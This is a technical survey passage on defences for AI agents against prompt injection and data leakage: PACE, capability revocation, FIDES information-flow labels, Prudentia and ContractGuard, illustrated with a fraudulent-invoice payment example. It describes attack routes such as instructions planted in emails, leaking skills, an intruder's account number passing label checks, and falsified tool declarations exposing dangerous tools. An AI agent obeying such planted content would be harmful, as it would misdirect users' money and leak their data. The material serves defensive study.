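In one example, a mail skill's code always sends an email with whatever body the model supplies, and the skill's written instructions tell the model how to compose that body. The instructions in a harmless version prescribe a fixed template, while those in a leaking version tell the model to include a secret from its context. Both versions have the same code and interface, so a reviewer who checks only those can't tell the versions apart.

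The theorem concerns one exit, meaning a point where data can leave the system. Let O(c, s) be the probability distribution of what leaves through that exit when the context is c and the secret is s. The exit is safe up to a tolerance δ if

d(O(c, s₀), O(c, s₁)) ≤ δ

for every context c and every pair of secrets s₀ and s₁. Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If the distance is small, an observer learns little about which secret the agent held.

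Suppose that the review gives a safe skill and a leaking skill the same judgement, and that an attacker can produce a context in which the leaking skill exceeds δ. A rule based only on this judgement must treat both skills alike. If it drops the run-time check, the leaking skill will break the safety condition in the attacker's context, so a sound rule must keep the check even for the safe skill.

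The theorem doesn't cover a review that examines enough of the agent's behaviour to tell the two skills apart, so review can still be useful. Li and colleagues also prove a positive result for the case where the code doesn't let the secret affect outgoing data and the model's inputs to that code don't depend on the secret. The mail skill fails the second condition because the model writes the message body. The paper doesn't consider trust based on the publisher's identity, such as a signed tool contract.

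### PACE's path check and effect check

Li and colleagues therefore put the decision just before each tool call, when the arguments are known and software can still stop the call. PACE freezes the proposed arguments and runs two checks.

The path check uses a graph of where values have flowed during the task. It looks for routes from untrusted or protected data to the effect of the proposed call, then finds the lowest-weight set of links whose removal breaks every route. Past calls have already happened, so PACE can cut only links in the current call. It can either block the call or sever every argument that carries the influence. Severing requires guarantees about the tool and the argument that designers can rarely give when a model chose the call, so the path check usually proposes a block. It would propose blocking Ana's payment even if Bob's invoice were genuine.

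The effect check compares the call with a capability that software compiles from Ana's request. The capability limits the authority's purpose, resources, arguments, budget, lifetime and further delegation. PACE reads only the trusted request when it creates the capability, so nothing the model writes can create or widen it. The check lists the call's effects and tests nine conditions, including whether the capability covers the operation, whether the data may go to the recipient and whether the request is still current. A second payment or a deletion would fail. How PACE treats the account number depends on how the compiler represents "the invoice in Bob's latest email".

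Li and colleagues define two configurations. In the certified one, PACE's final action must keep every dangerous path closed, and the final call must pass the effect check. The other can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check accepts it. It can also release some low-impact calls that fail parts of the effect check, and apply predefined repairs without checking the repaired call. All the experiments used this second configuration.

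### PACE's results

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. They made 79 comparisons of attack success rates, each for one kind of attack and one model. PACE alone had the lowest rate in 62 of them, tied for the lowest in 14 and did worse than a competitor in three. In those three, the competitor completed far fewer tasks. On the full benchmarks, PACE's task scores were at most 2.92 percentage points below those of an undefended agent.

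For AgentDojo, the table gives the success rate of the most successful group of attacks, followed by the share of tasks completed.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48.0% / 62.6% | 0.3% / 35.1% | 0.0% / 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 75.7% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 5.1% / 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 100.0% / 73.8% | 36.1% / 57.0% | 8.1% / 72.1% |

CaMeL's failure rates with the last two models are surprisingly high for a design meant to provide strong guarantees. But those guarantees cover only what the configured policies forbid, and Li and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves, so the figures may partly reflect how they set it up. PACE also had weaknesses. For example, 30.8% of attacks still succeeded with GPT-5.6-Luna on one version of InjecAgent, another benchmark for indirect injection.

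Li and colleagues also tested attacks that adapted to the defence. They took 30 AgentDojo cases in which the attacker's goal lay outside the authority compiled from the request, and allowed up to 50 attempts per case. The attacks succeeded in 21 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE. With only 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate against PACE extends to 11.4%.

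Those cases suit PACE best. An audit of all 629 AgentDojo pairs of user task and attack found that the attacker's call failed the authorisation condition in 375 (59.6%). In the banking tasks, it failed in only 60 of 144. PACE's other conditions may stop some of the remaining attacks, but authority derived from the request evidently still allows many of the payments an attacker would want. The adaptive test left out banking, so the perfect score on it is little evidence of how PACE would handle Bob's invoice.

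### What the tested configuration leaves unproved

Li and colleagues tested which parts of PACE mattered by switching them on and off over 1,167 matched cases with Qwen3.8-27B. PASB in the table is a benchmark for personal assistants. The full system includes a third component that mainly prevents unnecessary refusals.

| Configuration | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: tasks completed | PASB: attacks succeeding |
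|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% | 66.7% | 41.4% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 31.0% |
| Effect check only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Complete system | 0.0% | 67.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% |

The effect check provides most of the security with a much smaller downside than the path check. The complete system finished half as many AgentDyn tasks as the undefended agent in this sample, so the small loss on the full benchmarks doesn't hold for every mix of tasks. The comparison comes from one run with a single random seed, and Li and colleagues don't claim that it is statistically significant.

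In the AgentDyn runs, the path check found something to cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls. None of the cuts led to a safely rewritten call. The agent completed tasks because the effect check restored calls that the path check had blocked. Li and colleagues prove that a restored call leaves at least one path open from untrusted or protected data to the effect, even if the effect check correctly accepts the call.

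The experiments therefore don't establish how useful an agent with the certified guarantee would be, and the guarantee doesn't cover the agent that did well. The certified configuration can't restore blocked calls, so its task completion rate would probably be closer to the one in the "path check only" row. In Ana's case, it would usually refuse to pay any account number taken from an email. A version that makes the payment can't guarantee that no outsider's value reaches it.

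The tested configuration still keeps a narrower guarantee. If the software compiles the request correctly, the tool descriptions list every effect and no call bypasses PACE, an irreversible or outward effect beyond the user's authority can happen only through one of the unchecked repairs. Even the certified guarantee covers only flows that appear in the graph, and influence may not appear there if the model paraphrases a secret or a tool makes a hidden call.

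### Scope, expiry and revocation

The compiler that destroyed Tymshare's bills had a licence covering a whole directory when it needed only one file. Similarly, Ana's request justifies one payment, and the assistant doesn't need the power to pay after making it. If the assistant keeps that power, someone can exploit it with an email an hour later, even though the authority was legitimate when Ana gave it.

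Delegation creates further risks. *Delegation Without Trust* lists threats that include a stolen credential that an attacker uses elsewhere and a compromised sub-agent with more authority than its task needs. If Ana's assistant hands the payment to an accounting agent, it should pass on only the right to make this payment. In capability systems, this is called attenuation. A holder can derive a weaker capability from its own, but never a stronger one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* explains that macaroons implement attenuation by letting a holder add restrictions to a credential, such as a time limit, that can only narrow its authority.

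Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, built a monitor named PORTICO that also withdraws authority during a task. In his main example, a coding agent has to carry a new setting from one source file into another. A contract written in advance lets it use the first file from the start and request the second when needed:

1. The agent requests the second file. PORTICO finds a matching rule in the contract and issues handles, which are temporary references for reading and writing that file.
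2. The agent edits the file through those handles.
3. The relevant tests pass, which the contract treats as the end of this part of the work. PORTICO withdraws the handles and no longer offers them to the planner.
4. If the agent tries an old handle again, PORTICO rejects it before anything happens to the file.

The file's name stays in the conversation after step 3, but knowing the name no longer gives access. Bob's account number could likewise remain in the assistant's history without letting a later email trigger another payment to that account.

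Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never withdrew a grant. Both did equally well on the tasks, but PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse expired authority, while the other system allowed all ten. In a separate test of outdated write permissions, the forbidden effect happened in none of six cases with PORTICO and in all six without revocation. These small, controlled tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often agents misuse old permissions in ordinary work. PORTICO depends on a correct contract and a reliable signal that the subtask has ended. In a system that runs several calls at once, it must check a handle again immediately before the effect, or a call approved earlier may still go through after revocation.

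*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies similar limits to chains of agents. Each capability has a purpose and a maximum delegation depth, and withdrawing one also withdraws those derived from it. The paper also proves that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent a leak to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. Bob is such a destination when the assistant sends him Ana's confirmation. A capability can fix the recipient, allow only one message and then expire, but it would still let the assistant put her bank balance in that message. To stop that, the gate also needs the confidentiality label on the balance.

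## How labels decide what the planner may see and do

A gate that reads the confidentiality label on Ana's bank balance can block a message that would send the balance to Bob. Software can also use labels earlier, when a tool returns a result, to decide how much of it the planner sees. Costa and colleagues built a planner that does both, called FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System).

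The paper's simplest labelled planner can no longer make a trusted call once it has read Bob's email. FIDES keeps the email's text out of the planner's context so that its later decisions can stay trusted.

### One pass through the loop

FIDES stores hidden values in variables, as Willison's dual-model pattern does, but it hides only values that would make the context's label more restrictive. One pass works like this:

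1. A tool returns a result with labels on its fields. Bob's email, for example, has a trusted folder name and an untrusted sender, subject and body.
2. FIDES compares each label with the label of the current context. If showing a field would raise the context's label, FIDES saves the field and its label in a new variable and puts only the variable's name in the result. The planner can read the remaining fields as usual.
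3. The planner's model reads the history, including the variable names, and proposes a call. It can use a variable name as an argument.
4. FIDES expands the call by replacing each variable name with the stored value. The value keeps its own label.
5. The gate compares the labels on the decision and on the arguments with the tool's policy.
6. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result gets the join of the labels on the decision, the arguments and any data the tool may have read, and the loop returns to step 2.

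In the simplest planner, one model query produces the decision and all the arguments, so they share a label. FIDES expands variables at step 4, so one call can combine a trusted decision with an untrusted account number, and the gate can treat the two differently.

The planner has two tools for working with hidden values. One sends variables and a question to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable. The other opens a variable so the planner can read its contents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a plan in CaMeL can't depend on what the tools return, whereas a FIDES planner can open a variable and change its plan. But opening an untrusted variable makes the context untrusted.

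FIDES can in principle hide confidential values in the same way. Ana's balance is trusted but confidential, so showing it to the planner would raise the context's label from public to confidential. In their tests, Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted values and relied on the gate to protect confidential ones.

### The trusted-action and permitted-flow policies

For the check in step 5, let ℓ be the label on the decision to call a tool and ℓᵢ the label on argument i. A policy sets a limit π for the decision and a limit πᵢ for each argument. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom also worked on FIDES, allow the call if

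ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i

Here ⊑ is Denning's flow relation, so x ⊑ y means that information labelled x may move to a place labelled y.

The trusted-action policy is meant for consequential actions. It sets

π = (T, ⊤) and πₓ = (T, ⊤) for every argument x that must be trusted

T requires trusted integrity, and ⊤ allows any level of confidentiality. The policy's author chooses which arguments must be trusted. Costa and colleagues give the strictest version, in which the join of the labels on the decision and all the arguments must be trusted.

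The permitted-flow policy is for tools that send data out. For a call send(R, d), which sends data d to the recipients R, it sets

π_d = (⊤, R)

In the lattice of reader lists, a longer list is lower, so this condition means everyone in R must be on d's list of permitted readers. Under this policy, a confirmation that mentions Ana's balance can't go to Bob.

Permitted flow doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits the damage. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports and may post a public comment only if it has read nothing private. Text planted in a report could still make the agent post an unwanted comment, but that comment couldn't reveal a private file.

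A designer can require a call to pass both policies or accept one that passes either. Kolluri and colleagues use the either-or rule for tools that send data, so a secret may leave when no untrusted content has influenced the decision to send it, which is known as robust declassification. This rule protects Ana from an outsider but not from her own assistant's mistakes. If the assistant wrongly adds her balance to Bob's confirmation while the planner's context is still trusted, the message passes the trusted-action policy and goes out. Costa and colleagues assume that such a release is intentional. In their AgentDojo tests, they used the either-or rule for email and required both policies only for adding participants to a calendar event.

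### Paying Bob's invoice under two policies

Suppose Ana's assistant runs on FIDES. The planner requests Bob's latest email, and FIDES hides the sender, subject and body. The planner then has the quarantined model extract the account number and the amount, which go into two new variables labeled untrusted. The planner proposes a payment with those variables as arguments, and its decision is trusted because it has read nothing untrusted.

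The gate's response depends on which parts of the call the policy requires to be trusted.

| Part of the payment | Integrity label | If decision and payee must be trusted | If only the decision must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | Trusted | Passes | Passes |
| Account number | Untrusted | Fails | Not checked |
| Amount | Untrusted | Not checked | Not checked |
| Outcome | | Payment blocked | Payment made |

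Under the stricter policy, the gate blocks the payment even if the invoice really came from Bob. The planner receives notice of the block and can continue with the rest of the task. It shouldn't message Bob that it has paid him, but the gate would allow this because Bob's address and the message text are both trusted.

Under the looser policy, the money goes to whatever account is listed on the invoice. If an intruder sent the invoice, the intruder gets paid even though every part of FIDES worked as designed. Hiding the email may also remove a chance to catch the fraud, because a planner that can't read the invoice can't notice that the payee isn't Bob.

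Costa and colleagues tested the looser policy in AgentDojo, where the gate checked the integrity of the decision to send money but ignored the labels on the arguments. The attacks in those runs planted instructions for the agent to follow, so the results are weak evidence about how the policy handles an invoice that contains the intruder's account number but no instructions.

If Ana's bank has Bob as a saved payee, a policy could require a trusted account number and accept an untrusted amount. The planner would take the account number from the bank's list and the amount from the invoice. An intruder could still inflate the amount, but the money would go to Bob. This doesn't help when Ana pays somebody new.

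The payment receipt inherits the account number's untrusted label, so by default FIDES hides the receipt from the planner too. The tool's developer would need to give the bank's status field its own trusted label to let the planner confirm that the payment succeeded.

### Why the message may be untrusted when its recipient may not

For a tool that sends messages, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, while letting the text draw on untrusted content such as web search results. An outsider who controls the recipient argument can have the whole message sent to himself. An outsider who controls only the text can mislead the recipient the user chose, but can't send the message to someone else.

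Ana might want the confirmation to quote the invoice number from Bob's email. If the address is trusted but the body isn't, the worst result is usually that Bob reads a wrong number. If the policy required a trusted body too, the assistant couldn't quote or summarise anything from an outsider without approval.

An untrusted body can still cause harm. When the quarantined model summarises several emails, one of them could make the model return an empty summary, and the gate would let the assistant send it. Some AgentDojo attacks try only to insert a false recommendation into the agent's answer, and FIDES isn't designed to stop them. The argument for allowing an untrusted body also depends on a human reading the message. If Bob's accounting software acted automatically on incoming messages, the body could determine a consequential action.

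Links can also leak data, since a web address can carry it to whoever runs the site. In the AgentDojo tests, a message with an untrusted link therefore failed the permitted-flow check even if all its recipients were allowed to read the text.

The body's confidentiality label also matters when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an assistant to deal with his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures yet, has written as well. After the assistant has read both emails, the label on its reply is

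{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The assistant therefore can't send the reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, he would be on both lists and the assistant could send it. The label covers anything the assistant writes after reading the two emails, so even a reply to Marco about lunch would need approval.

### Context tainting and the two kinds of task

Context tainting happens when a planner reads data with a more restrictive label than its context. The context takes on that label, and so does everything the planner proposes afterwards. If Ana's planner opens the variable that holds Bob's email, it can no longer make a trusted decision to pay anyone, including a payee the bank already knows. The order of steps can therefore determine whether a task succeeds. A planner that makes its consequential calls first and opens the email last is blocked less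 often.

Some tasks never require the planner to open anything. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data contained. Let D be the set of possible states of the data, and S(d) the set of sequences that solve the task in state d, ignoring queries to the model. The task is data-independent if

⋂ S(d) over all d in D ≠ ∅

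For example, a user may ask the agent to send the top three emails in the mailbox to a colleague. The agent reads the emails and passes them on in a variable, and those two calls are correct whatever the emails contain. If the user asks for a summary of the emails, the quarantined model can write it, and the planner's steps still don't depend on the text. Ana's request is similar, because the planner can pay "the account in this variable" without knowing the number.

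A data-dependent task requires different tool calls for different data. In one example, the user asks the agent to read the top three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The planner can't decide whether to create the event until it has some information about the emails. If it reads them in full, its context becomes untrusted, and a strict gate will block the call that creates the event. FIDES can limit the planner to a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model, but that answer is still untrusted, so a strict policy has to make an exception for it. Ana's task would become data-dependent if she asked the assistant to do whatever Bob's latest email requests.

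### What FIDES cost on AgentDojo

In 2025, Costa and colleagues published results for GPT-4o and o1, both OpenAI models from 2024. They averaged five runs on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings.

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the simple planner with GPT-4o and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because the planner could open untrusted variables and then act on what it read. With the checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three against FIDES, but the researchers rejected them after reading the logs. AgentDojo sometimes counts an attack as successful when the agent proposes a forbidden call, even if a policy check blocks it.

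AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. The labels therefore covered the attacks by construction, which makes the zero result less impressive. The test couldn't show how FIDES performs when somebody labels a field wrongly.

The table shows the share of tasks completed without any attack.

| Setting | Data-dependent tasks | Simple planner, no checks (GPT-4o) | Simple planner, checks (GPT-4o) | FIDES, checks (GPT-4o) | FIDES, checks (o1) |
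|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 10% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 44% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack messages | 43% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

With checks on, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the simple planner with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1. But averaged over the four settings, it still completed about 34 points fewer than the simple planner without checks with GPT-4o, and about 23 points fewer with o1.

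Travel is the exception, where the simple planner lost nothing because the policies let many of the tools run in an untrusted context. FIDES did worse than the simple planner there with GPT-4o because the model handled variables badly, and using o1 removed most of the difference. In banking, many of the failures were intended. Several tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when outsiders could have written the file.

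Some successes are also questionable. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planner the amounts and dates but hid the descriptions. The planner judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without opening any of the descriptions. The gate correctly allowed the change because nothing untrusted had reached the planner. The benchmark counted the task as complete. The policy check can confirm that untrusted data didn't influence a decision, but not that the planner had enough information to make it.

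### Counting the approvals an agent needs

Agents with defences like FIDES complete fewer tasks under strict blocking, but Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair because products without such defences often ask the user to approve consequential actions. GitHub Copilot Chat in Microsoft's code editor, for example, runs read-only tools without approval but requires it for others. A gate that can check labels needs to request approval only for calls that break the policy.

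They propose two measures of how far an agent can work alone. For a task i, let τᵢ be the sequence of calls the agent makes and v(τᵢ) the number of those calls that break the policy. The approval load, which they call HITL load (for "human in the loop"), is

approval load = Σ v(τᵢ), summed over the tasks the agent completes

The other measure is the task completion rate with at most k approvals per task. For n tasks,

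TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

TCR@0 counts only tasks the agent finishes without asking for approval, while TCR@∞ also counts tasks that need any number of approvals. Earlier studies, including the one on FIDES, compared defended agents at TCR@0 with undefended agents at TCR@∞.

In Ana's case, a policy that requires a trusted payee adds one approval for the payment, so the task counts towards TCR@1 but not TCR@0. If the policy requires only the decision to be trusted, the payment needs no approval, and the agent scores better even though it may have paid an intruder. The measures are therefore useful for comparing agents under the same policy, but a better score under a looser policy isn't an improvement in security. Kolluri and colleagues adopted the policies from the FIDES tests, including the one that ignores the payee's label, so their approval counts for payments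 would probably be higher under a stricter rule.

Prudentia extends FIDES by giving the planner the labels and each tool's policy. FIDES enforces the policies without showing them to the planner, so its planner may open a variable it didn't need and then have a call blocked. Prudentia's planner must write down why it needs to open a variable and which calls will follow. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data once instead of approving each later call.

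The published AgentDojo results compare the two with four OpenAI models. Each cell gives the figure for FIDES, then for Prudentia.

| Model | Completed without approval (TCR@0) | Completed with unlimited approvals (TCR@∞) | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% / 42.5% | 56.3% / 61.4% | 7.8 / 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% / 59.1% | 64.3% / 69.8% | 18.8 / 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% / 59.4% | 75.7% / 73.2% | 36.8 / 19.2 |
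| GPT-5 | 57.1% / 72.7% | 78.9% / 80.0% | 41.3 / 7.3 |

In their main results, Kolluri and colleagues report that Prudentia raised the share of tasks completed without approval by up to 9 percentage points over FIDES (with o3-mini) and reduced the approval load by a factor of up to 1.9 (with o4-mini). With GPT-5, the newest model tested, the gains were larger, at 15.6 points and a factor of about 5.7, though these results appear only in an appendix. With GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, FIDES did better on both measures. Planning around a policy evidently requires a capable model. All four models are now well behind the strongest ones.

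The approval load counts only tasks the agent completes, so a low load can reflect a low completion rate. With GPT-4o, FIDES needed only 7.8 approvals partly because it completed few tasks. Labels still save approvals without any clever planning. With o3-mini, adding labels and a gate to a simple agent cut the load from 48.2 to 32.4 without changing which tasks it completed.

Prudentia also ran on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. It needed no approvals, and no attack succeeded with any of the four models tested. Without the defence, between 15% and 61% of attacks succeeded. Prudentia completed between 50% and 85% of the tasks, depending on the model and the website. But the user's only tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post. Both are data-independent, so the planner never needed to open untrusted text.

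The extra planning makes tasks slower and more expensive. With GPT-4o, an average AgentDojo banking task cost 0.4 US cents for the simple labelled agent, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. With o4-mini, the average number of turns per banking task rose from 3.4 for FIDES to 7.9 for Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce the expense or the number of turns. A few cents is little to pay for a safer bank transfer, but the delays would be noticeable in routine work.

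Neither measure shows whether users approve the right calls. Kolluri and colleagues ran the tasks without attacks and assumed that the user would approve every legitimate call and reject every malicious one. Ana may not be able to tell Bob's account number from an intruder's, so fewer requests would help mainly by giving her more time to check each one.

The measures also don't count harm done through the agent's answers. In one run that Kolluri and colleagues report, the user asks for a link to reset a password. The search finds emails from two senders, and Prudentia opens them without asking the user because no consequential call will follow. It then gives the user a link from one of the emails. The run counts as needing no approval, although the user could lose the account by following a reset link from the wrong sender.

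### The experimental release in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft released a version of FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. At release, it supported only Python. Developers add it through one configuration object, which installs two components around the agent's tool calls. One attaches and combines labels, and the other checks the policy before a tool runs.

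The release uses the trusted and untrusted integrity labels and three confidentiality levels: public, private and "user identity", which covers personal data and credentials. A developer can specify that a tool refuses untrusted content, or set the highest confidentiality level it accepts. By default, the framework hides untrusted results in variables and blocks calls that break the policy. Developers can have it ask the user instead of blocking a call, or turn enforcement off and use only the labels.

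These settings apply to a whole tool, so they offer no obvious way to require a trusted payee while accepting an untrusted amount, which the paper's policies can do. Microsoft's announcement says that a tool set to refuse untrusted content won't run if any of its inputs come from an untrusted source, but Microsoft's documentation describes the check only in terms of what the planner has read so far. The difference matters for Ana, whose assistant would pass the account number in a variable without reading it. The announcement implies that the framework would block the payment, but under the documentation's description the payment might go through.

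The two documents also give different defaults for unlabelled tools. According to the announcement, the framework treats these tools as trusted and public, and Microsoft asks users whether a stricter default would be better. According to the documentation, their results default to untrusted and public, and only individual pieces of content without a label default to trusted and public. If the announcement is right and a developer forgets to label the mail tool, an intruder's invoice would get a trusted label, and the payment would pass even a policy that requires a trusted payee.

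The documentation says its default "fails closed", but this is true only of integrity. An unlabelled tool that returns Ana's bank balance would mark it as public, and the gate would let the assistant send it to anyone. The documentation also says a tool without its own labels takes the combined label of its inputs. A mail search whose query contains only Ana's words would then return trusted results, which conflicts with the stated default. Until Microsoft resolves these inconsistencies, developers should label every source explicitly.

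Microsoft also describes experimental support for labels outside Agent Framework. It covers GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, and GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. The server marks content from public repositories as untrusted and public, and content from private repositories as trusted and private. Marking private content as trusted is safe only if everyone who can write to the repository is trustworthy.

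An MCP gateway from the same project can label individual arguments and evaluate a separate policy for each tool. In a sample policy for a chat channel, the gateway allows a message if the context is trusted. Otherwise, it looks up the channel's current members and allows the message if all of them may read it. If some may not, it asks the user and lists the people who would gain access.

Approval requests in Agent Framework are less informative. They show the tool and the label that caused the block, so Ana would learn that untrusted content had affected a payment, but not that the account number came from an email. Microsoft lists this as a limitation. Another limitation it lists is that once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes that text.

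## Facts vouched for by an identified issuer

When a gate stops Ana's payment, the approval request can at best show her that the account number came from an email. She needs to know whether the account is Bob's. No label contains that information, but Bob's bank has it. If the bank provides confirmation that software can check, the gate can compare it with the invoice.

A fact attestation is a checkable statement by an identified issuer that a particular fact holds. The name is only descriptive. No single standard design bears it, and it covers several designs that deal with quite different facts. An attestation from Bob's bank might have these parts:

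| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Bob's bank |
| Subject | The account number on the invoice |
| Claim | Bob's company holds this account |
| Scope | Confirming the payee of a transfer |
| Time | Issued at 9:00 today, valid for one hour |
| Verification rule | Check the bank's signature, then compare the name and number with those in the proposed payment |

An attestation without one of these parts is easy to misuse. If it doesn't name its subject, somebody can attach a genuine statement about Bob's account to a different number. If it has no scope, a program could treat the bank's confirmation as permission to pay Bob any amount.

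### What a valid signature shows

Most of these designs use digital signatures. The issuer computes a signature from the statement and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since.

The statement can still be false, for example if Bob mistypes his own account number on an invoice and then signs it. It can also be out of date if the bank closes the account an hour after signing. And the issuer may have no right to make the claim. Bob's bookkeeper Erik could sign a statement that Ana has approved the payment, and his signature would be valid, although only Ana can approve it. Besides a signature check, the verification rule therefore needs a limit on age, a list of what each issuer may vouch for and, where possible, a comparison with another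 source.

### Declarations that decide which tools the planner sees

Some gates depend on statements about the tools themselves. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, examine a gate from their own earlier work called Risk-Aware Causal Gating. It hides dangerous tools until the task needs them, so that even a planner which obeys every instruction in an email can't call them. The gate learns about each tool from a declaration, which they call a contract. Four of its fields matter here:

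- the preconditions, which must hold before the tool can run
- the effects, which hold afterwards
- the risk, which is low, medium or high
- the required authorisation, which applies unless the risk is low

Let s be the set of facts established so far, R a tool's preconditions and α its required authorisation. The tool can run if R ⊆ s, and it has authorisation if its risk is low or α ⊆ s. The gate searches for the lowest-weight sequence of tools that leads from s to the user's goal, with a penalty for risky tools that lack authorisation. It then shows the planner the first tool in that sequence. If that tool is high-risk and lacks authorisation, the gate hides it and offers a low-risk tool that can supply what is missing.

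For Ana's task, the mail tool might need only her request and produce the invoice details. The payment tool might need those details and an approved payee. The gate would show the planner the mail tool first, then a tool that asks Ana about the payee, and only then the payment tool.

The gate cannot independently check what a tool does. If a third-party tool falsely declares that it needs only Ana's request and completes the whole task, the gate treats it as the least demanding route and offers it immediately. Training the model to resist injected instructions doesn't fix this, because the false declaration changes the gate's decision without having to influence the model.

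A dangerous tool with a false "low risk" label usually stays hidden, because the gate considers risk only for tools on the route to the goal. Iyer and Babu falsified the fields of unguarded declarations, separately and in combination. False preconditions and effects together exposed the dangerous tool every time. A false risk level alone exposed 25% of the target tools, as did an empty authorisation list, presumably where the target was already on the route. Neither false preconditions alone nor false effects alone exposed any.

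The paper concludes that the integrity of the effects matters most, but its results suggest that the effects and the preconditions matter together. Raising the penalty for risky tools from 0 to 100 made no difference to the strongest attack, in which the tool was also declared low-risk, because the gate took both the route and the risk from the same false declaration.

### ContractGuard and what each layer misses

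ContractGuard, the defence that Iyer and Babu propose, corrects the declarations before the gate reads them. It has three layers:

1. Signed provenance checks who signed a declaration. If the signer isn't trusted, ContractGuard substitutes a trusted reference copy, or removes the tool if no copy exists. This layer doesn't examine what a trusted signer has declared.
2. Comparison with the attested reference checks the four fields against the reference copy and restores any that differ. It catches a trusted supplier that claims too much, such as the maker of a calendar tool who declares that the tool can approve payees. It can't catch a tool that behaves differently from a correct declaration.
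3. The run-time check compares what a tool returned with its declared effects and discards the rest. If the calendar tool returns a payee approval that it never declared, the gate doesn't count that approval.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded as Iyer and Babu added each layer to the ones before it.

| Fault | No guard | Signatures | With reference comparison | With run-time check |
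|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| An untrusted signer falsifies preconditions and effects | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A trusted signer claims an authorisation the tool may not give | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A tool returns an undeclared authorisation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The second fault is the Erik problem in another setting. The signature is genuine, but the signer had no right to make the claim.

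These results come from a symbolic benchmark, in which tools only add facts to a list and a simulated agent obeys every injected instruction whose tool it can see. The attacker tries to expose eight of the benchmark's 100 tools. Iyer and Babu also let the attacker choose any of 256 combinations of false fields, signers and run-time behaviour for each target. The attacker succeeded against seven of the eight targets when there was no guard or only one or two layers, but no combination worked against those seven when all three layers were present.

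The search also led Iyer and Babu to improve the design. An early version of the reference comparison checked only which authorisations a tool could produce. The simulated attacker kept the trusted signature and emptied the dangerous tool's list of required authorisations, so Iyer and Babu extended the comparison to all four fields.

The eighth target was the tool that transfers funds. The benchmark task could legitimately authorise it, so the gate exposed it without any attack and the search stopped early. Ana's task could also authorise the tool, because she has asked for a payment. ContractGuard can keep the tool's declaration accurate, but the declaration doesn't contain the account number, so an accurately declared tool will still pay an intruder instead of Bob if it is given the intruder's account number.

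Iyer and Babu then replaced the simulated agent with six hosted models: Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite from Amazon, and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran two kinds of attack, with 24 trials for each model and condition. Without ContractGuard, false preconditions and effects succeeded in 100% of trials on every model. Undeclared run-time effects succeeded in 88%, and the funds tool accounted for the shortfall from 100%. With all three layers, both success rates fell to zero. Such uniform results are unsurprising, since no model can call a tool that is missing from its list. They confirm that current models call the exposed tool, but they provide little evidence about attacks outside the modelled fields.

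### The reference copy

ContractGuard's protection depends on the reference copy. An attacker who can replace that copy, or forge a trusted signature, can make ContractGuard restore values of their choice. Iyer and Babu say the system offers no defence in that case, and they compare the assumption to the way secure web connections rely on certificate authorities. They assume a signed registry of tools but don't build one, and they leave key management and revocation to others. Still, one registry is easier to protect than every tool description from every supplier.

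The reference copy can also go out of date. If the supplier changes what the mail tool does and honestly declares the change, ContractGuard will restore the old declaration until somebody updates the copy. The tests with honest declarations showed no loss of completed tasks, but those declarations already matched the reference. The benchmark also left out the time signature checks take.

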